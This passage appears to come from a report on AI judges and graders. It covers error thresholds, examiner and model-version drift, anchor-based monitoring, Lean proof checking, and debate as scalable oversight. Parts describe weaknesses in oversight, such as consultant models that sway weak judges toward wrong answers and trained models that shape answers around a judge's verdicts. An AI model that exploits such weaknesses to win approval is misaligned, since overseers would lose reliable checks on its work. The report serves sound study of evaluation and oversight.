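This gives little reassurance about unexpected answers. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model attempted a problem, so an answer that lost its reward once would probably earn it the next time. A judge that doesn't recognize an approach may reject it every time, and then the errors never average out. Even random errors did more damage when they affected individual answers instead of whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with errors in individual answers, 0.891 with errors in whole groups and 0.900 with none.

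*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) considers how rejecting valid answers affects a training method that adds a reward for giving a variety of them. If a checker rejects 10% of valid answers at random, the incentive for variety shrinks by 10%. A checker that always rejected one approach would presumably remove all incentive to explore it.

### Choosing the balance

Making a judge more lenient usually reduces wrongful rejections and increases wrongful acceptances. The right balance depends on how costly each error is. Suppose a judge gives a reliable probability *p* that an answer deserves credit, and let *A* be the cost of a wrongful acceptance and *R* the cost of a wrongful rejection. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pR*. The judge should therefore accept when

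*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.5. If a wrongful acceptance is four times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the threshold rises to 0.8. If a wrongful rejection is three times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the threshold falls to 0.25.

The earlier comparison of FactForm with the yes-or-no judge treated both errors as equally harmful, but which judge is better depends on how harmful each error is. If half the answers are correct, the yes-or-no judge is better only when a wrongful acceptance is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If 80% are correct, it has to be more than 10 times as harmful.

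In a benchmark, wrongly rejecting an answer and wrongly accepting one are often about equally harmful, and it matters more that these errors affect all the models alike. A developer can grade the answers with both a strict and a lenient judge. If the two judges rank the models differently, experts should label the disputed answers before anyone relies on the ranking. A developer who is choosing a confidence rule should compare the candidate rules on answers that people have labeled without seeing the answer key.

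In training, wrongful acceptances generally seem to do more harm than wrongful rejections. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, random rejections at a rate of 10% lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while random acceptances at the same rate lowered it to 46.8. Accepting near misses did far more damage in the experiment with decimal sums. Plesner and colleagues also compared training with two AI judges that each recognized over 90% of correct programs. The best score was 0.871 with one judge and 0.704 with the other, whose acceptances were less often right. These were single runs, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

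However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tests that actually let some wrong programs through, and found only a limited effect on performance on new problems. For training, it is sensible to use a strict first check and then a second check on the answers it rejects, as *TinyV* does. The developer needs to measure how many wrong answers the second check accepts. If a question or a type of answer never earns a reward, someone should inspect the grading even when the average error rate is low.

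In an exam, a wrongful rejection can deny one person a qualification, and accurate grades for everyone else don't make up for it. Lowering the threshold for all candidates would also give credit for wrong answers, so it is better to send uncertain answers to an examiner. A judge that approves work for immediate use, such as medical advice, needs a high threshold because people may not catch a wrongful acceptance in time. A judge that only decides which answers an expert will read needs a low one, because the expert can throw out a bad answer in a few minutes but will never see a good one that the judge has rejected.

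## Keeping the standard steady over time

An audit measures a judge's error rates on one set of answers at one time. A few months later, those rates may be wrong because the judge or the answers have changed. Exam boards have long dealt with changes in their human examiners, and many of their methods also work for AI judges.

### How examiners drift

Raters drift when their implicit standards change, according to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) from ETS, the American organization that runs the TOEFL exam. Drift can change how severely or accurately they score, or how they use the scale. The invented scores below show how one examiner might mark the same four essays before and after each kind of drift.

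| Essay | At first | More severe | Less accurate | Narrower use of the scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Only the change in severity moves the average, so an exam board that watched averages would miss the other changes, which can do more damage. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, simulated exams in which a statistical model used the examiners' marks to sort essays into score categories. Changes in severity hardly affected how many essays the model sorted correctly, but there was a larger effect when examiners became worse at telling good essays from bad ones. A model can estimate how severe an examiner is and adjust for it, but it can't recover distinctions the examiner never made.

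Hoskens and Wilson (2001) studied how examiners' scoring drifted on an essay question in California's Golden State Examination. They estimated each examiner's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the table leaders, who passed them on to examiners. The examiners drifted towards the average severity of the group. A planned comparison with examiners who got no feedback did not work, probably because the table leaders influenced both groups. They also found signs that some examiners favored extreme scores or particular score categories.

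Examiners don't always improve when they drift towards the group's average. If most of the group rejects a valid unexpected answer, an examiner who used to credit it may learn to reject it too.

A much larger study found no drift in the raters as a group. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* analyzed 644,670 scores that raters gave to answers experts had already agreed how to score. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters were off by about 0.16 points on average, and this error barely changed over the weeks of scoring. But individual raters varied considerably from day to day.

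The study also estimated that differences between raters accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy and differences between answers for 22%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Accuracy therefore depended much more on which answer was being scored than on who scored it, so a check on examiners, or on an AI judge, needs a good variety of answers.

### The standard defenses

Exam boards use **anchor answers**, real answers whose scores several experts have agreed on. Examiners study them in training and can look at them while marking. ETS recommends that the set include different approaches at each score level, as well as atypical answers.

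**Hidden scripts** are also answers with agreed scores, but supervisors mix them in with new answers so that examiners don't know which are which. In one of ETS's case studies, about every 20th answer is a hidden script, and in the other, where scoring is less frequent, every 10th is. Because experts set the scores beforehand, hidden scripts measure examiners' accuracy directly.

In **double scoring**, two examiners mark the same answer independently. Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, says 10–20% of answers are usually double-scored. Double scoring measures consistency but not accuracy.

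Palermo also points out that correcting disagreements is unfair when only some answers have a second score. Suppose two students give equally good answers and the first examiner gives both a 0. If a second examiner reads only one of them and gives it a 1, a supervisor may raise that student's score, while the other student keeps the 0. The same would happen if a developer ran a second AI judge on a random tenth of the answers and corrected only those.

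In **trend scoring**, examiners rescore old answers. In the ETS case study, staff mix 2,000 answers from the previous three years, including at least 25 at each score level, with new ones. If answers that originally scored 2 now average above 2.25 or below 1.75, staff investigate.

### A trend-scoring table

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the obvious way to analyze rescored answers can give the wrong result. The following example uses invented numbers.

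Last year, examiners gave credit to 75% of the answers to a question. The exam board now has this year's examiners rescore 100 answers that got credit and 100 that didn't. It also has a second examiner's scores from last year for another 200 answers, chosen in the same way.

| First score last year | Credited by a second examiner last year | Credited by this year's examiners |
|---|---:|---:|
| No credit | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
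| Credit | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Total | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The obvious analysis is to compare the rescored answers' old and new scores. Last year 100 of them got credit, and this year 20 + 80 = 100 did, so the standard seems unchanged.

But last year's second examiners credited 120 of the 200 answers, not 100. Some answers are borderline, and a second examiner will score a few of them differently. Across all of last year's answers, the gains and losses would cancel out, because 30% of the 25% without credit would gain it and 10% of the 75% with credit would lose it, which is 7.5% of all answers each way. The sample has 100 answers from each group, so with no drift it would show 30 gains and only 10 losses. Compared with that baseline, this year's examiners are clearly more severe.

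Donoghue and Sgammato therefore compare this year's scores with last year's second scores separately for each original score. One of their measures is Cliff's *d*, the chance that a randomly chosen new score is higher than a randomly chosen old one, minus the chance that it is lower. For answers that originally got no credit, it is

*d* = 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.10.

For answers that originally got credit, it is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9, which is also −0.10.

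Their best-performing overall measure weights the change at each original score by how common that score was:

*E* = Σ *w*(new average − old average) / √(Σ *w*²*s*²),

where *w* is the weight and *s* is the standard error of the change. The weights here are 0.25 and 0.75 and the standard errors are about 0.061 and 0.050, so *E* is −0.10 / 0.041, or about −2.5. If there had been no drift, a value this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

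In their simulations, the usual paired test gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers from each score level. The weighted measure gave false alarms about 2% of the time, however the sample was chosen. A fixed limit such as ETS's 0.25 has the same weakness as the paired test. In the example, answers that originally scored 0 would average 0.30 on a second reading even if nobody's standard had changed.

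### How AI judges change

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. Its standard can also shift when the provider replaces the model or developers edit the prompt or rubric, though not because it gets tired or picks up habits from colleagues. When one judge grades every answer, any change to it affects them all.

The difference between runs is usually the smallest of these problems. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each made three scoring runs over 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in severity between judges. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Averaging several runs made the scores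 steadier but left them biased in the same direction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found that repeated runs add little when their errors are correlated.

Changes between model versions can be far larger. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in every pair. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 had scored them 45 points higher than Sonnet 4. Anyone who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year's exam and the next would have given equally good students much lower scores.

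Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, on 183 randomly chosen papers, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, on 60 papers. Running the same version twice on a set of 24 papers changed at most five verdicts.

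It isn't obvious which version was better. On those 24 papers, 31% of the human reviews favored acceptance, compared with 82% of the reviews by Opus 4.6 and 12% of those by Opus 5.5. On another set of papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73 even though their acceptance rates were 44 points apart. A developer who checked only the correlation would have missed most of the change.

Part of the drop came from the written criticism in the reviews. When Guo removed the scores and had other models rate only the criticism, reviews by Opus 5.5 still led to fewer acceptances. They listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6, and a similar share of these had support in the paper's text. A newer judge may be harsher because it finds more faults, so developers should check whether the additional faults are real before raising its scores to match the old ones.

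The same prompt change can affect versions of a model differently. When Guo replaced the long system prompt with a single line, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate fell to 57%, while none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted widened the gap between the two versions to 79 points.

### Three kinds of version change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three updates to open models that scored research proposals. Their classification closely matches the kinds of drift found in human examiners:

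- **The scores shift but the order holds.** Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Developers can correct this by adjusting the scale.
- **The order changes.** No adjustment of the old scores can fix this, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones. The new judge has to rescore everything.
- **The judge stops distinguishing.** The updated Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Developers should not use such a judge for that task.

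A new version of the judge that is harsher only on unexpected answers belongs to the second kind. Suppose that two valid answers, one expected and one unexpected, both used to score 0.9, and the new judge still gives the expected one 0.9 but gives the unexpected one 0.5. Raising all the scores would overrate the expected answer and still underrate the unexpected one.

Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 checks on a fixed set of proposals before switching judge models. The choice of proposals affects how large the difference between models appears. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the fixed set, which included deliberately clean and flawed proposals. On ordinary proposals, the difference was only 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

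Sunkavalli tried an even smaller check, having the old and new versions score the same 20 essays. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts, but detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. The check also requires access to the old version, and the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the study. A developer should therefore save the old judge's scores on the anchor answers and compare versions before the old one is withdrawn.

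### Watching a judge continuously

A provider may also update a model without telling anyone. If the average score of a chatbot's answers then falls, its developer can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or the judge got harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with a set of anchor answers that people have scored. The judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new answers. The anchors and their human scores never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

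Testing for a change after every new score causes many false alarms, because each test is another chance to mistake noise for a change. A common test repeated this way raised an alarm in 75% of Li's simulations in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, at each anchor, bets that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100, however often someone checks. Suppose the judge used to match the human scores on average and now scores every anchor 0.2 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. With a moderate fixed bet, the money grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 units after 49 anchors. Similar bets cover greater leniency and each of the other qualities being scored.

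With 200 anchors, this method detected a real version change in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. Li notes that the method is less sensitive to a change that affects only one topic. It would also be less sensitive to a change that affects only unexpected answers, if the anchors include few of them.

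### When the answers change and the judge does not

Li's anchors are unaffected by changes in the incoming answers, which makes them useful for detecting changes in the judge. But when the incoming answers change, wrongful rejections can rise sharply even if the judge stays the same, and the anchors won't show it.

Suppose a judge rejects 2% of the valid answers that are listed in its key and 20% of those that aren't. These and the following numbers are invented. At first, 10% of valid answers are unlisted, so the wrongful rejection rate is

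0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%.

Then a new model comes along that uses a wider range of approaches, and 40% of its valid answers are unlisted. The rate is now

0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 2% = 9.2%.

The judge rejects more than twice as many valid answers, even though it hasn't changed. The next table adds a version of the judge that rejects 30% of unlisted valid answers and still rejects 2% of listed ones.

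| | 10% of valid answers unlisted | 40% of valid answers unlisted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original judge | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Harsher judge | 4.8% | 13.2% |

Now suppose the developer collected 200 valid anchor answers at the start, 180 listed and 20 unlisted. The original judge will reject about 7.6 of them (3.6 listed and 4 unlisted) both before and after the new model arrives, because the anchors are the same. The harsher judge would reject only about two more, which is easy to mistake for noise.

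The developer can reveal the problem by adding, say, 100 recent valid answers that aren't in the key and reporting their results separately. The original judge would reject about 20 of them, with a margin of error of about 8. Combining that rate with the current 40% share gives the true figure of 9.2%. Running the previous version of the judge on these new anchors would also help. If it rejects about as many, the answers have changed and the judge probably hasn't. The old anchors should stay in the set to allow comparison with earlier results.

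The overall wrongful rejection rate can also fall for a bad reason. Models trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to avoid forms it rejects, as the experiments with math notation showed. If training reduced the share of unlisted answers from 10% to 2%, the wrongful rejection rate would fall from 3.8% to about 2.4%, even though the judge would be just as likely to reject an unlisted answer.

The new anchors should come from a random sample of recent answers that experts have labeled as they would for an audit. Successful complaints involve only answers the judge rejected, so taking anchors only from them would make its rejection rate look far too high. If half of all answers are valid and 40% of those are unlisted, a random sample of 500 answers yields about 100 new anchors. If only 10% of the valid answers are unlisted, getting that many anchors takes a sample of about 2,000.

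ETS also recommends reviewing anchor answers regularly, because the way people answer a question changes and old examples can become obsolete. In one of its case studies, staff review any hidden script that fewer than 60% of raters score correctly. An expert checks the agreed score, and poor agreement alone is not enough reason to remove an answer. A developer who automatically dropped the anchors that a judge often gets wrong would lose the unexpected answers first.

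## Judging new results that have no answer key

Anchor answers work because experts have already agreed on their scores. New results have no agreed scores, so they are the hard case for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that people can't easily check. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) define scalable oversight more narrowly, as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than people.

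The usual kinds of grounding don't fit new results well. Reference answers and published sources describe earlier work, and people write criteria with earlier work in mind. The judge may also be unable to solve the problem on its own, which is when it most needs a reference.

Even experts have trouble writing sound questions at this level. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a review of 56 research-level challenges from a benchmark called CritPt. The official solutions aren't public, so specialists in each subfield solved the problems themselves. They found errors in 21 of the challenges, repaired 19 and dropped the other two. They also found five errors by the model under test.

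### What a proof checker does

In mathematics, a computer can check a new result without a reference answer. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that can express both statements and their proofs. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

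Suppose a model has proved that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Checking this in Lean takes three steps:

1. **The statement.** Someone writes the claim as code: `∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2`, for every natural number *n*. Here *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1, so the terms are 1, 3, 5 and so on.
2. **The proof.** The model writes code that derives the claim from definitions and earlier theorems. Lean expands this code into elementary steps.
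3. **The check.** A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones and whether the proof ends in the statement.

The kernel's check does not depend on how convincing the argument sounds. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this check far more stringent than asking another language model whether a proof looks right.

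In 2026, people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running the same proof through several checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. He also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its reliability.

### What people still have to check

Lean can't check whether a statement matches what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean covers all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as one of them. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

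Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the claim about odd numbers still had the condition *n* < 10 from an early test, Lean would accept a proof that covers only ten cases.

An expert can usually read a statement quickly, but sometimes it depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard's example is the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because the theorem would be false if the list left out a real group,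 though a list with a superfluous entry might still pass.

OpenAI's release in October 2026 shows why the statement matters. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. A step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the previous one, so a proof checker would have rejected it.

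For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never said the code covered everything. A judge that credited any paper with working code would treat about 13% of these main theorems as checked when they weren't.

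### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. They used four criteria from Buzzard's blog:

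| Criterion | How the communities met it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

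The first criterion is the one software can't settle, and in this case people had already met it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the statement, even by accident, to fit what the new proof showed. A benchmark developer can do the same by having experts write and vet the formal statement along with the question.

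Someone also has to check what the proof assumes. In Lean, an author can declare a claim as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

Checking by hand is much slower. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, but they were still working through it on November 24. The comparison is a little unfair, because he had not finished writing up his proof.

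### Why an unexpected route costs nothing extra to check

An AI judge with a marking scheme has to decide whether an unfamiliar proof deserves the same points as the expected one. A proof assistant's kernel has no expected proof to compare against. It would accept both the induction proof about odd numbers and a formal version of the proof with a growing square of dots, because each reaches the same statement by valid steps.

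Fermat's Last Theorem is a real example. Buzzard had been formalizing a modern proof when Anthropic announced in September 2026 that one of its models had formalized the theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the model took a different route, based on a 1995 account of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Nobody had to decide how much credit the older route deserved. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof to compare with.

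But someone has to write the formal proof first, and an unusual route may need mathematics that Mathlib lacks. This used to take a prohibitive amount of effort. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's model wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Compiling them still takes a powerful computer. Buzzard ran out of memory on his own machine and needed one with 96 processor cores.

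Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is important or teaches anyone something. Williams writes that Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that it isn't yet possible to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. If a rubric has a criterion for insight, someone still has to judge insight separately.

### Checks in other fields

When a formal proof isn't available, developers often fall back on a second model and human judgment. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes passing research-level proofs back and forth between the model that wrote them and ChatGPT, partly to verify them. For some problems, people then chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

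Outside mathematics, better evidence usually has to come from the real world. The table shows how four kinds of check could apply to the earlier proposal to ease the 8 o'clock jam on a town's only bridge by starting the factory shift half an hour later.

| Check | On the bridge | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | A second team counts the cars again | Whether the jam is regular or a fluke of one week | What causes it |
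| Experiment | The factory starts later for two weeks | Whether the jam ends when the shift moves | Whether this would last, or work in another town |
| Prediction | The answer forecasts next month's traffic | Whether its explanation fits new data | Whether another explanation fits as well |
| Splitting | The judge checks separately when the shift starts and how many workers cross the bridge | Which part of the argument fails, if any | Whether the parts together support the conclusion |

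How much replication a finding needs depends on how surprising it is. Suppose a replication detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. The chance that the effect is real then changes as follows:

| Before any replication | After one failure | After one success | After two successes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 17% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 46% | 93% |

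If experts consider a finding as likely as not to be true, one successful test makes it fairly secure. A surprising finding is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right after one successful test, but a second makes it about as secure as the first finding. A sensible judge would therefore ask for more evidence of a surprising result without rejecting it for being surprising. The second test counts this much only if it is independent of the first, because two teams that use the same faulty traffic counter can repeat the same error.

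Nobody knows the outcome of a prediction when the author makes it, so the key can't influence the answer. But predictions are impractical as a reward in training if the outcome is years away. People also have to agree beforehand on how to measure the outcome. For example, nobody could determine exactly when India's population had passed China's, even afterwards.

### Splitting a claim into parts

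Splitting an argument into steps is useful when a judge can assess the steps but not the whole. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two versions. In iterated amplification, developers combine answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one. The paper's own protocol helps a person decide whether to accept one model's answer. The person bases acceptance only on passed checks, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim.

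This limits wrongful acceptance, but it can increase wrongful rejection. Suppose a valid argument has 20 steps, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps. If the judge rejects the argument whenever a step fails, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the judge catches a false step 90% of the time, requiring every step to pass three independent checks would reduce the chance of missing a false step from 10% to 0.1%. But it would also raise the chance of rejecting the valid argument to 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

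The rate is probably worse for an unexpected argument, since its steps are less familiar. If a step fails, the judge should therefore re-examine that step rather than reject the argument outright. The judge also has to check that the steps together establish the conclusion, because a list of true statements about the bridge doesn't by itself show that a later shift would end the jam.

### Debate and critique

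Another approach is to have AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge that can't easily check it alone. In debate, two models usually argue for opposing answers, while in consultancy, one model argues for a single answer. Consultancy is risky if the model has to defend a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

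Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate in which one model proposes an answer, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with a known outcome that the judge couldn't see. In the consultancy condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

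The table shows how adding a critic changes macro F1, the measure used earlier for HealthBench. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, first without the critic and then with it.

| Model that answers and criticizes | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro F1, in points | Judge did its own check |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
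| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

A critic clearly helped the first three judges, though the gain for Qwen3.5-35B was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. For the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarized the critic's view instead of testing it. That these problems explain why the two judges did not clearly benefit is a plausible hypothesis, based on only five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring, before relying on a critic, whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can and how often the judge tests the critic's view.

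Where the critic helped, the share of incorrect answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is encouraging, because a critic could also talk judges out of good answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, so developers can leave out further rounds of argument.

Leaving the critic free to agree probably helped. Models asked only to review a claim tend to find something wrong with it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims with known flaws, and a person checked 100 of the reviews. All 100 contained criticism, but 56 missed the actual flaw. A judge should therefore test whether a critic's objections are true before marking down a new result.

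In these experiments, Elasky and colleagues did not count correct but surprising answers separately. Each visual puzzle has only one right answer, so no valid alternative was possible. An unusual program could be correct, but the researchers don't report how the judges treated such programs.

### Conclusions the judge did not expect

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing surprising conclusions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, so the true statement would have seemed unlikely to them. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will doubt a statement about American limits on the supersonic market.

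The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before, but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Debate did not consistently improve AI judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave the judges a true or false belief in their instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may partly have been following their instructions, so the figures could exaggerate how firmly a judge would hold a belief of its own. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

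Discussion can make judges less likely to credit an answer that only a few of them recognize as valid. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A developer who uses several judges should therefore choose different models and record each verdict before any discussion.

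This study used only settled facts, which the debaters could have learned in training. When a result is new, both debaters may be unsure whether it is right, and every published source the judge has may contradict it. How well debate works in such cases is still an open question.

### AI reviewers and new research

Peer reviewers judge research papers without an answer key. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyzes 320 written comments from a survey about this pilot. Respondents praised the AI reviews for thoroughness and for catching technical errors that human reviewers missed, but complained of factual errors and misreadings.

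Catching a technical error is a different skill from recognizing a good new idea. A reviewer can find a wrong equation by working through the paper, but a paper's importance depends partly on what other researchers later do with it. Misreading is a particular worry with novel papers, because a model may mistake an unfamiliar claim for a familiar one that resembles it. The survey comments can't show how often this happened.

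Overall scores from AI reviewers are a poor guide too. In Guo's comparison, 82% of reviews by one version of Claude favored acceptance, compared with 12% of reviews by a later version on the same 24 papers. A new result might therefore get a low score from the later version only because that version is harsher.

A better test would compare AI reviews with what happened to each paper afterwards, such as whether others replicated its findings. The outcomes would have to be more recent than the judge's training data, which could otherwise contain them. Experts would also need to label the surprising papers in advance, so that the researchers could count how many of those held up but had received low scores from the judge. Agreement with human reviewers is not enough, because they may have undervalued the same papers.

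### When the evidence is silent

Often none of these checks settles whether an answer is right. A note drawn from Wikipedia doesn't mention the claim, and nobody has written a formal proof or repeated the experiment. The judge then needs a default. It can reject the answer until someone shows that it is right, or leave the verdict open and refer the case to someone else.

The case for rejecting unsupported claims by default depends on how many are false and how much harm the false ones do. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. Errors also spread, as when one sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's papers. Rejecting by default also gives submitters a reason to provide evidence, which they can often do with less effort than the judge.

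A lack of confirmation is not evidence against a claim. A judge that rejected every OpenAI paper without Lean code would have stopped the three withdrawn papers, but also more than 390 others. FactForm also rejected some correct answers when its note didn't address them. In GRPO training, withholding a reward can also make a valid but unexpected route less likely.

People can also make good use of an open verdict. The Riemann hypothesis is unproven, but mathematicians have not treated it as false. According to Williams, they have written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if it were true.

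Holding verdicts open leaves people with a lot of work. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of their verdicts reached that level. Referring the rest to an expert would mean sending on almost three-quarters of the cases, and a quarter of the verdicts kept would still be wrong.

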